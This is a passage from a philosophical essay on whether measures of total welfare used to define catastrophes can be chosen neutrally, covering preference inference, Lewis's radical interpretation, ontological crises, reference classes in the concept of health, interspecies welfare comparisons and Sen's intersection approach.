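Assuming perfect rationality is too strong, because it implies that people want every mistake they make. In an example from the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a man gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser. If he is always rational, he must have planned to do this. Assuming approximate rationality allows for accidents, but someone still has to specify how much error to allow and of which kinds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that inferences about what people want can be very sensitive to errors in these assumptions.

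*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what different assumptions let us infer about the preferences of an agent that is still learning what to do. If we assume only that it has no regret, meaning roughly that in the long run it does about as well as it could have done, we can find its preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. We might learn that Nadia prefers tea to coffee and water, but not whether she prefers coffee to water. A value functional often requires this information. We can learn more if we assume that she makes mistakes in a regular way, picking an option less often the worse it is for her. But people do not fully fit this model either, because it requires them to estimate the value of each option perfectly.

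Beliefs add another unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even if people always choose the option they think is best, researchers cannot infer their rewards, their beliefs and how much they discount the future together from their choices alone. A man who saves nothing for old age may care little about his later years, expect to die young or expect his children to support him. Researchers can separate these possibilities by adding assumptions, for instance that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities.

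Experiments can sometimes help. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards are on a different scale, and proposes intervening to tell them apart. But interventions do not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation, including experimental ones.

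### Looking inside the being

A natural reply is that people have brains as well as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this with the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds that hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this round, and her choice is rational for both.

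If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if it is below one half. However, this would settle what she wants only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and brains have no labelled variables.

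Facts about the brain can still rule out some explanations. Suppose scientists find a circuit in Nadia's brain that scores each drink and a second circuit that selects the drink with the highest score. That would be strong evidence against the view that she acts purely from habit. If the second circuit selects the drink with the lowest score instead, it would be much more natural to say that the scores measure how much she dislikes each drink, though we could also say that she chooses the drink she wants least. To prefer the first reading, we have to assume that a want normally leads to actions that satisfy it. Knowing the circuits therefore reduces the number of assumptions we need, but does not remove all of them.

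### Lewis on interpreting Karl

The philosopher David Lewis had already considered which assumptions might be enough in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the state of every particle in his body, but does not yet know what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how far the physical facts determine the rest. His answer uses six principles from our common-sense theory of persons, two of which bear directly on what Karl wants.

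The Rationalization Principle requires us to attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. In Nadia's case, it favours the explanation that she likes tea. But it leaves many other explanations open, because we can attribute different desires to someone if we also attribute different beliefs. Karl may walk to the kitchen because he wants coffee and thinks there is some there, or because he wants a saucer of mud and thinks there is one there.

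Lewis's Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as "desiring what he ought to desire". Lewis takes what Karl ought to desire to be what we desire, or would have desired in his place, allowing for differences in evidence and upbringing. He expects readers to object that this is only our opinion, and replies that going by an opinion we don't hold would be no better.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that critics often misread Lewis by relying too much on this early paper. In his later work, Lewis accepted that principles about how wants fit behaviour and evidence leave the contents of those wants very uncertain. He therefore added what he called principles of humanity, which favour contents we find intelligible over those we don't, such as his example of a basic craving for a saucer of mud. According to Elliott, Lewis also thought that common sense involves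 expecting only a modest degree of rationality, and he called the common-sense distinction between more and less rational people descriptive.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* questions whether such principles can determine a single answer, because three interpreters with different desires will each find a different interpretation charitable. It also examines mathematical theorems that derive beliefs and desires from preferences. In Richard Jeffrey's version, a person's preferences fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its desirability. A probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10 give the same product as 0.6 and 5, so we may not be able to tell whether the outcome's desirability to the person is 10 or 5. Other versions give a unique answer but assume more consistency than any real person has, or require facts about the person's mind that the interpreter does not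 yet know.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he declared that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations could satisfy all his principles perfectly, this would show only that some principles were missing. He called this a credo, acknowledging that it was a statement of faith. Even if further principles exist, they may not be neutral.

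In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because there are other beings of Karl's kind. Comparing Karl with them could help with unusual cases. If a brain state makes most people reach for tea, we might call it a desire for tea even in the rare person who reaches for coffee because of it.

### Which of these assumptions are evaluative

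Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumptions" to mean beliefs about people's rewards and planners that we cannot derive from observation. They treat their theorem as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's view that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But a premise can go beyond the evidence without being evaluative. The claim that Nadia likes tea does not imply that tea is good for her or that anyone ought to give her some. Those conclusions need a further premise, such as the preference theory of welfare.

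The assumption that wants usually lead to actions that satisfy them is not evaluative in the sense used here, because it does not imply that anything is good or bad. It is part of how we tell wants apart from fears and habits, and someone who thought satisfying wants had no value could accept it. This assumption is enough to make the reversed explanation of Nadia's choices very unlikely.

Whether charity is evaluative depends on the reason for it. An interpreter may assume that Karl wants roughly what she wants because they are both human and grew up in the same town. These similarities are ordinary evidence about Karl, and they would be just as useful if the wants they share were worthless. But if she assumes that he wants knowledge rather than mud because knowledge is worth wanting, she relies on a view about what is good. Lewis's phrase "what he ought to desire" suggests the evaluative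 reason, while his allowance for Karl's training fits the non-evaluative one.

The hardest cases require us to distinguish a mistake from an unusual want. A man who saves nothing for old age may be short-sighted, or he may care less about his later years. If we call his behaviour a mistake because a comfortable old age would be better for him, we make an evaluative assumption. If we call it a mistake because he says so, we rely on a fact about him, but we also have to decide why his words count for more than his spending.

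The history Sedated, in which a drug keeps everyone in bliss, raises the same difficulty. The earlier example stipulated that the drug changes what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the effects of drugs and other manipulation can also be described another way, in which people keep their old wants but the drug disables the planner that turned those wants into actions. Both descriptions fit everything people do before and after the drug, but nearly all of their present desires are satisfied under the first and most are frustrated under the second. If scientists found the old ambitions intact in people's brains but cut off from action, that would support the second description. Preferring it only because a life of bliss seems poor would rely on an evaluative assumption.

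### Wants that match nothing in physics

Even if we knew exactly what a being wanted in its own terms, we would still have to translate those wants into the terms of the value functional. Oesterheld's utility functions assign numbers to complete physical histories, but people want things such as friendship and justice, and few have preferences about particles.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the original goal may have no definite meaning in the new model.

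De Blanc proposes looking for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible. He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation his program found matches each end of the four-place corridor with the same end of the five-place one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

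The result is less obvious if the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the fourth of the five places a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, because it treats the new middle place as roughly half of each old one. But "the third place" could also mean the third from the left, which would still be the third of five. De Blanc's method chooses between these readings without judging which is better for the agent, so it seems neutral. It is harder to say whether the method is arbitrary. De Blanc himself calls it ad hoc, and it works only for a certain class of models.

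Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values generally depend on things we infer rather than observe, such as other people's happiness. We want those people to be happy, not just to seem happy. But our concepts may not refer to anything real. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that want. Wentworth adds that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour cannot show how much they care about people their choices will never affect.

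*Natural Latents* (2025) offers a partial answer by proving when agents with different models of the world can be sure of translating a concept. Roughly, we must be able to work out the concept's value from either of two parts of the world, and once we know that value, we must learn nothing more about one part by examining the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a plausible example. We can measure it in either half of the container, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one half from the details of the other. A goal about temperature could then survive the change from classical to quantum physics. But the paper presents its conditions as a first step, and people still have to work out which of their words refer to such concepts. *Values*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, lists ontological crises among the problems the field has to solve.

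Neither approach helps much when people's wants concern things that may not exist. Suppose the people of a village want the spirits of their ancestors to be at peace, and a new dam will flood the graveyard. If there are no spirits, we might say that nothing can satisfy this want, so the dam makes no difference to it. We might instead take the want to be about keeping the graves undisturbed, which the dam would prevent, or about honouring the dead, which the villagers could do equally well with a monument on higher ground. We could ask them what they would want if they learned that there were no spirits, but they might give different answers, and some might stop caring about the graves. If we choose the translation that keeps what seems worth caring about, we make a value judgement. De Blanc's method would avoid that judgement, but it compares models by their predictions, so it gives little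 guidance if the villagers' belief in spirits predicts nothing they could observe.

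## Whether choosing the class of beings and the scale brings values back

Even if we knew exactly what every being felt and wanted, and had agreed which of these things made up its welfare, we still could not calculate the value of a history. We would also have to decide which beings to include and how much of one being's welfare balances a given amount of another's. Philosophers of medicine have long argued about whether a decision very like the first is purely technical or involves value judgments.

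### Health and its reference class

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) tries to define health without judging anything to be good or bad. He compares each organism with a reference class, a group whose members share a functional design, such as "an age group of a sex of a species". The normal function of a body part is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction within that group. An organism is healthy if all its parts are ready to perform their normal functions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some ability below that level. The reference class is limited to one age group because being unable to walk is normal for a newborn but not for an adult.

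Boorse points out that a condition's harmfulness is often a poor guide to whether it is a disease. Being short can spoil a life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox was a disease even when catching it saved people from smallpox. He accepts that biologists' interests partly determine the goals by which they identify functions, and he takes survival and reproduction from physiology textbooks. Once those goals are set, whether a kidney contributes to them is a question of fact.

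Kingma (2007) replies in *What is it to be healthy?* that who counts as ill depends on the choice of reference class. If heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would count as normal and the drinkers as healthy. Boorse therefore needs a factual reason to allow a class for women but not one for heavy drinkers. He cannot say that heavy drinkers' livers are diseased, because that is what his theory is supposed to establish.

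Boorse describes a proper reference class as natural and uniform in design, but Kingma argues that these terms do not distinguish proper classes from improper ones. Having Down's syndrome and being male both occur in nature, have a genetic basis and make people resemble one another. Frequency does not distinguish the classes either, since short-sightedness is common and queen bees are rare.

She then imagines a rival theory, XST, which is the same as Boorse's but also divides people by sexual orientation. Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function among men. Boorse accepts this, but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. Under XST, homosexuality is normal among homosexual people and therefore healthy. Kingma finds no fact that shows which theory is right. She concludes that Boorse's definition is free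 of values only after someone has fixed the classes, and that fixing them is an evaluative choice.

### Boorse's answer

Boorse answers that he is analysing a concept that medicine already has, and that the rival concepts exist "only in the minds of philosophers". Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, describes Boorse's analogy. If we defined a mare as an adult female mammal instead of an adult female horse, a sow would be a mare. We reject this definition because people don't use the word that way, which requires no value judgement about sows.

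Werkhoven thinks this answer is incomplete, because medical usage might reflect doctors' values. He proposes a test that does not depend on usage. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, we have to compare people who have it with people who don't, so the condition cannot define a reference class. This rules out short-sightedness and sexual orientation but allows sex, because it makes no sense to ask whether being female is a disease.

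Age is a problem for the test, as Werkhoven partly admits. Doctors have had the same problem in diagnosing osteoporosis, a weakening of the skeleton common in old age, as Binney (2022) discusses in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*. Under the World Health Organization's definition, a woman has osteoporosis if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Suppose young women average 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and women of eighty average 78 with the same spread. An eighty-year-old with a density of 74 has osteoporosis because she is 2.6 standard deviations below the young average, but she is normal for her age, at only 0.4 below the average for women of eighty.

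Boorse knows about this case and suggests that old age may not be a true stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right comparison for everyone older. He concedes that this would make the menopause a disease. His suggestion also fails to explain why, as Binney shows, doctors compare elderly men with young *women*. Binney argues that they do so because they want to predict fractures, and the risk of a fracture rises as bone density falls, whatever the patient's age or sex. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) reports that doctors who diagnose low bone density in children also adjust the reference class according to what they already know about health and disease.

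Boorse is right that we can report which class doctors use, and calculate how far a patient falls below its average, without making a value judgement. But the osteoporosis case shows that doctors sometimes choose a class because of the harm they want to prevent. By the standard used here, a definition chosen for that reason is not neutral. Kingma's later work allows for this because, as *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* explains, she separates how a theory measures dysfunction from the justification for measuring it that way. Values may be present in the justification even when the measurement involves none.

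Still, Kingma's original conclusion goes further than her argument supports. If no fact selects the class, the choice may be arbitrary without being evaluative. Broadbent (2017) takes this position in *Health as a Secondary Property*. He agrees that Boorse has no objective justification for his classes, and asks why we shouldn't also divide people by postcode or make of car. Yet he denies that disease is value-laden. To tell whether a particular choice is evaluative, we have to look at the reasons for it.

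### The welfare of beings of a kind

A value functional that judges each being by what is normal for its kind has the same problem. Suppose breeders produce a strain of chicken that grows so fast that most of the birds can barely walk. A lame bird is normal for the strain but badly disabled compared with chickens' wild ancestors. We might choose the wild birds as the standard because a bird that can barely walk is obviously badly off, but that is an evaluative reason. If we choose them instead because biologists put both birds in one species, we need a reason to think that welfare depends on the species rather than the strain.

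Catastrophes make the choice harder because they can change what is normal. In the history Oppressed, every being's welfare falls from 6 to 1. If the reference class is everyone alive at the time, nobody is below average, so the event doesn't count as a catastrophe. Boorse needs a separate clause for injuries that the environment inflicts on everyone. A theory of catastrophe could instead compare each being with the population before the event. This works for a sudden takeover, but if conditions worsen a little in every generation for five hundred years, someone has to decide which generation to treat as normal.

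Hedonism and desire theories avoid this difficulty because they do not refer to what is normal. A lame chicken's pain is the same whichever birds we compare it with. But these theories still have to identify which beings have a welfare.

### What makes something a welfare subject

Philosophers have proposed three main conditions for being a welfare subject. A being may have to be sentient, meaning it can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. It may have to be an agent, with goals or desires. Or it may only have to be alive. An oak is alive but presumably neither feels nor wants anything. A robot might pursue goals for years without feeling anything. We can also imagine a simple animal that feels warmth and pain but cannot want anything or act on what it feels.

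Each condition fits a theory of welfare. If welfare is pleasure minus pain, only sentient beings can have any. If it is the satisfaction of desires, the robot may qualify, provided its goals amount to desires. If it is the fulfilment of biological functions, the oak qualifies. Some desire theorists add that satisfying a desire benefits a being only if the satisfaction feels good or the being is aware of it, which would exclude an unfeeling robot.

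Excluding the robot from a value functional need not permit us to treat it as we like. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes concern for a being's welfare from respect for its authority to direct its own life, even if it does so unwisely. He asks whether a being could deserve respect because it is autonomous, even if nothing is good or bad for it. If so, someone who took over such a robot's life might wrong it without lowering total welfare.

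Whether an animal feels pain is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. But no experiment on oaks could show whether a being without feelings can fare well or badly. Answering that requires a view about what is good for a being, so choosing the condition a being must meet to have welfare depends on the same value judgement as choosing a theory of welfare. Leaving out some welfare subjects takes a further judgement, unless we make the claim conditional on the restriction, as in "if only humans count, value falls by half".

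### Whether one theory must hold for every subject

Eden Lin defends invariabilism, the view that a single theory of welfare applies to all welfare subjects, in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). Variabilists think that subjects as different as human adults, babies and bees may need different theories.

One of Lin's arguments concerns theories that require sophisticated mental abilities. A theory might hold that people benefit only from getting what they value, and that to value something they must believe it is good. Newborn babies have no such beliefs, but their lives can go well. A defender of the theory therefore has to say that it applies to adults and that a simpler theory applies to babies.

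In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* (2016), Lin imagines a newborn called Baby who feels a lot of pleasure and hardly any pain. Suppose a hedonistic theory puts his welfare at 8. As he grows up, his pleasures and pains stay the same. One day he becomes able to value things, but for a while he values nothing. If the sophisticated theory now applies to him, his welfare falls from 8 to 0 at best. Lin finds it implausible that merely gaining an ability could do this, and concludes that the sophisticated theory is false of adults too.

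A variabilist could reply that the change is gradual, with pleasure mattering a little less each year, so there is no sudden drop. This also makes the result easier to believe, because a man of thirty who enjoys himself all day and cares about nothing does seem to be missing something that a baby is not. But a single theory can also explain this. Pleasure and valued achievements may be good for everyone, although babies can have only pleasure. The man is then worse off than he could be, but he still has his 8 points.

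Lin's argument works because Baby passes from one kind of mind to another during a single life. A chicken never becomes a human being, so the argument does not rule out combining hedonism for chickens with a simple desire theory for humans. A variabilist who takes this view would need a way to compare a unit of pleasure in one species with a unit of satisfied desire in the other.

Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, uses "invariabilism" for a different view, that anything good for someone in one context is good for them in every other. He argues against it by imagining a miserable prisoner who learns just before he dies that gorillas can't swim. This knowledge doesn't seem to benefit him, even though knowledge may often be good for people. Someone could agree with Fletcher and still be an invariabilist in Lin's sense, by holding that knowledge benefits any being only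 in certain contexts.

If Lin is right, anyone defining a value functional has to choose only one theory instead of several, which leaves less room for arbitrary choices. But the argument starts from the judgement that Baby's life is still going well, so it does not make the choice neutral.

### The zero and the unit

Economists usually derive a utility function from a person's preferences among gambles. If those preferences satisfy the consistency axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then some function u represents them, and so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. Changing a changes the unit and changing b moves the zero, as when we convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

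The choice of scale doesn't matter when we compare preferences within one life. We can say that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as her preference for tea over water, because the ratio is the same on every scale. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka. We could double every number in Bob's utility function without changing any fact about him.

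A sum of utilities depends on how each utility function is scaled. Oesterheld's value functional adds up the utilities of every structure in a physical world. He acknowledges that the utility functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but that 2u counts for more in the sum. He sets the problem aside, or hopes that it is fair enough to treat all structures alike when inferring their utility functions.

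The position of the zero matters when we compare total welfare between histories with different numbers of beings. Suppose one history has 10 beings with a welfare of 2 each, and another has 15 with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 20 and 15, so the first is better. If we move the zero by adding 5 to every score, the totals become 70 and 90, and the second is better. To compare totals across populations of different sizes, we need to know which lives are neutral for the beings who live them.

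### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's reply

In the early twentieth century, many economists argued that moving income from the rich to the poor raises total welfare, because an extra pound means more to a poor person. The economist Lionel Robbins objected in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that we can observe that someone prefers one thing to another, but we can't compare the size of two people's satisfactions by observation or introspection.

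Robbins explained in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) how he had come to this view. He had read of a high-caste Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but could not see how to prove him wrong scientifically. He was still willing to count people equally in politics, and thought that economists who did so should admit that this was not a scientific conclusion.

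*The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) sorts economists into three groups. Some thought that comparing people's utilities was a value judgement and should play no part in economic policy. Others agreed that it was a value judgement but were willing to base policy on it. The rest considered it part of scientific economics.

John Harsanyi thought that such comparisons could be factual. He argued that we make them all the time by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing. This relies on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that two people will react to a situation in much the same way once we allow for the known differences between them. We cannot prove this, but we need a similar assumption to believe that other people have feelings at all. Under this postulate,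 the Brahmin would have to point to some difference between himself and the untouchable that could explain a tenfold difference in happiness.

Harsanyi's reply is convincing for human beings. The similarity postulate goes beyond what we can observe, but it does not imply that anything is good or bad, so a comparison based on it can be neutral. However, it only lets us infer similar feelings in similar beings. Two people with the same toothache are probably in about the same amount of pain, but the postulate provides little basis for comparing a person with a carp.

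### Which comparisons each rule needs

In Sen's framework, we determine how much comparison an aggregation rule requires by checking which changes to the welfare numbers would leave its ranking of histories the same. The rule does not need the information that such a change destroys.

| Aggregation rule | Changes that never alter its ranking | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of the worst-off being | Putting everyone's numbers through the same increasing function | Levels |
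| Total, with the same beings in every history | Multiplying all numbers by one positive constant, and adding a separate constant for each being | A common unit |
| Average, with different beings in different histories | Multiplying all numbers by one positive constant, and adding one constant to them all | A common unit and comparable levels |
| Total, with different numbers of beings | Multiplying all numbers by one positive constant | A common unit and a common zero |

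Knowing how strongly each being prefers one history to another is not enough for any of these rules. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if we know the strength of each individual's preferences but cannot compare them between individuals.

One rule does avoid such comparisons by measuring each being's gain relative to some fixed history and multiplying the gains together. Doubling one being's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. But the rule makes sense only when everybody gains. If two beings lose 2 and 3, the product is +6, the same as if they had gained 2 and 3, so the rule can't be used to identify catastrophes.

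### Two beings and three outcomes

Without a factual comparison, we could still use a mathematical rule to put utility functions on a common scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study rules that give every utility function the same value of some statistical property. The best-known rule gives them all the same range, so that everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1.

Suppose there are three outcomes, X, Y and Z. One being, Ann, gives them utilities of 1, 0 and 0. Another, Ben, gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Both utility functions already have a range of 1, so X and Y tie with a total of 1 each, and Z gets 0.5.

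We could instead equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Ann's utilities have a mean of 1/3, a variance of 2/9 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. Ben's have a mean of 1/2, a variance of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. Dividing each being's utilities by their standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. X then scores 1/0.47, or about 2.12, and Y scores 1/0.41, or about 2.45. Ben now has more influence because his middling view of Z makes his utilities less spread out, so the rule scales them up more.

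Other rules give other results.

| What the rule makes equal | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | X and Y |
| Variance | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 | Y |
| Gap between highest and mean | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Y |
| Gap between mean and lowest | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | X |
| Average difference between two outcomes | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | X and Y |

Sen used a rule equivalent to the fourth to argue that there is no special reason to consider the range fair. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli made the same point with the third.

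### Whether any of these rules is neutral

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance because they think it best gives everyone an "equal say". They define "equal say" precisely in two ways. Under the first, reasonable assumptions can lead to variance, the range or the average distance from the median. Under the second, they can lead to variance or the average difference between outcomes. Only variance can result from both definitions, and they consider the assumptions that lead to it the most natural.

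A collaborator on the project was less satisfied, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed" to find a principled rule. The post also notes that under any acceptable rule, a being could gain influence by misreporting its preferences.

The rules also depend on how we list the outcomes. Suppose Y comes in four versions that differ only in the colour of a door, which neither Ann nor Ben cares about. If we count each version as a separate outcome, equal variance gives X about 2.68 and every version of Y about 2.62, so X is now best. Copies don't affect equal range, but an extreme outcome can. If we add an outcome that Ann rates at −1 and Ben at 0.5, Ann's range doubles and her preference for X over Y counts for half as much. Y then beats X, even if nobody could ever bring the added outcome about.

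Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reduce this problem by applying the rule to all the choices someone might face, weighted by their probability, rather than to one choice at a time. They show that working one choice at a time can lead to recommending A over B, B over C and C over A. It can also give very different stakes the same weight. If Ann will be tortured unless Ben drinks tea instead of coffee, a rule that considers only this choice weighs her torture and his drink equally. Including all the choices Ben might face avoids this, because some of them involve torture for him too, so his taste for coffee takes up only a tiny part of his range. The method still requires someone to set the probabilities of those choices.

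An equal say is a political ideal, and a good reason to use one of these rules when people vote or bargain. But a scale chosen for that reason is not neutral. We might instead adopt the rule as an estimate of how much each being's welfare really varies. Equal ranges would then be a factual hypothesis, which Harsanyi's similarity postulate would support for human beings. Applied to all animals, the hypothesis implies that a shrimp's best and worst states are as far apart as a person's.

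### Comparing species

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate these gaps. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* explains that a charity would want such estimates because it cannot decide how to divide its money between people, pigs and chickens without comparing what each would gain.

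The organisation's Moral Weight Project searched the scientific literature for about ninety traits that might show how intensely an animal can feel, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. The researchers used several mathematical models to turn the results into welfare ranges relative to the human range, then adjusted these for the probability that each species is sentient. The median estimates published in 2023 were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. The estimates were very uncertain. For chickens, the 5th percentile was 0.002 and the 95th was 0.869. Suppose a chicken and a person both suffer as badly as they can, and the worst state lies the same fraction of the range below neutral for both. At the median estimate, the suffering of about three chickens then equals that of one person. The number of chickens is 500 at the 5th percentile and just over one at the 95th.

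These numbers can change which history is better. In the earlier example, halving a population of 100 people gave more room to 200 animals, whose scores rose from 1 to 4. This was a gain when a point of animal welfare counted as much as a point of human welfare. If we treat each score as a position on the species' own range, we have to multiply the animals' scores by their welfare range. Halving the human population then raises total value slightly, from 703 to 712, if we use the figure for pigs, but lowers it from about 666 to 566 if we use the figure for chickens.

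The project's main assumptions, which it states openly, are that hedonism is true, that the best possible pleasure is as good as the worst possible pain is bad, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whichever species has them. These are evaluative assumptions, at least when someone uses the results to decide what to do. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that replacing hedonism would probably change the estimated differences between humans and other animals by a factor of less than ten, because pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it. A perfectionist who thinks pleasure and pain are a small part of welfare will not accept this. Changes within that range also matter here, because dividing the pig's figure by two is enough to make halving the population a loss.

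Browning (2023) raises a difficulty for hedonists too, arguing in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that the data cannot settle comparisons between animals. Suppose two hens go through the same treatment and one releases twice as much stress hormone. She may be twice as distressed, or her body may produce more hormone for the same amount of distress. Scientists usually assume that a given hormone level indicates the same distress in both birds, as Harsanyi would. The more two species differ, as a hen and a trout do, the less reason there is to make this assumption.

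Uncertainty about ranges also makes the choice of unit matter, a difficulty that researchers call the two envelopes problem. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or one hundredth of it. If we measure in human units, the chicken's expected range is (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505, so two chickens slightly outweigh one person. If we use the same evidence but measure in chicken units, a person's expected range is (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5, so it takes 51 chickens to outweigh one person.

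One solution is to use human units, because we know our own feelings directly but have to infer a chicken's. This reason does not assume that humans matter more, so the choice of unit may be neutral. But an alien scientist who reasoned the same way would start from alien feelings and could rank the same histories differently.

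## Whether agreement among value functionals can make the choice non-arbitrary

Every value functional considered so far depends on disputed choices, such as a theory of welfare, a class of beings or a common scale. We could avoid choosing a single functional by counting an event as a catastrophe only if it is one under every admissible functional, meaning every functional that meets some minimum standard. A hedonist and a perfectionist could then each accept the verdict for their own reasons.

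### Sen's intersection approach

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) worked out the underlying method for comparing how well people live. He starts with a list of things that make a life go well, such as being well nourished and well housed, but does not say how much each is worth. One life is better than another if it has more of something on the list and no less of anything else. Sen calls this ranking the dominance partial ordering. It is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as a life with better food and one with better housing.

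We can treat rival rankings in the same way, by keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree. In a passage from *The Idea of Justice* quoted in *Unlocatable Justice* (Bénicourt, 2010), Sen calls these shared comparisons the "intersection" of the rankings.

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) argues that the gaps can remain even after sound reasoning. He imagines a man called Ashraf who can either stop terrorists from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, where nobody would die, or stop them from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this assertive incompleteness, as opposed to tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove.

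In either case, Ashraf can still make a reasonable decision. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Saving Nineveh and saving the thousand people are both maximal, so he can reasonably do either, but he cannot reasonably let both attacks happen.

### The four histories again

The earlier example measured the welfare of 100 beings in four ways: by their pleasure, their present desires, their earlier desires and the use of their capacities. For each measure, we can take the total, the average or the welfare of the worst-off being, which gives 12 functionals. Suppose all 12 are admissible, and we still define a catastrophe as a loss of at least half the value of the status quo.

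| History | Functionals by which it is a catastrophe | Place in the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 4 of 12 (those that use the total) | Below the status quo |
| Sedated | 6 of 12 (those that use earlier desires or capacities) | Unranked against the status quo and Halved |
| Oppressed | 12 of 12 | Below all the others |

Oppressed is the only case that is a catastrophe by every functional. Whether Halved is a catastrophe depends on the functional, but it still ranks below the status quo because it is worse by total welfare and no better by any other rule. The functionals' results for Halved differ only in how much has been lost, while their results for Sedated differ in whether anything has been lost.

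Some philosophers would call Sedated and the status quo incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry, the word can describe two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. If Sedated and the status quo were equally good, a slight improvement to the status quo, say from 6 to 6.1 on every measure, would make it better than Sedated. But the improved status quo and Sedated would still be unranked, because Sedated scores higher for pleasure, at 9.

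By Sen's advice about maximal options, an official who put the drug in the water would be choosing as reasonably as one who did not, because nothing ranks above Sedated. Anyone who thinks the drug would be a disaster will object that some of the 12 functionals should not be in the set.

### Which functionals are admissible

Suppose we add a functional that scores each being at 10 minus its pleasure and takes the total. Oppressed raises every being's score on this functional from 4 to 9. Oppressed is then no longer a catastrophe by every functional, so the example contains no catastrophes. If we instead remove functionals from the original set, keeping only the four that use total welfare, Halved becomes a catastrophe along with Oppressed.

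A theorem makes this point general. A quasi-ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, but if it ranks A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it must rank A at least as good as C. Donaldson and Weymark (1998), in *A quasiordering is the intersection of orderings*, show that every quasi-ordering is what some set of complete rankings have in common, and Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, gives another proof. For example, the rankings "A, B, C" and "B, A, C" agree that C comes last and leave A and B unranked. Someone who wanted Oppressed to rank above the status quo could therefore find a set of rankings that agree on it. The method excludes no conclusion by itself, because the result depends entirely on which rankings are in the set.

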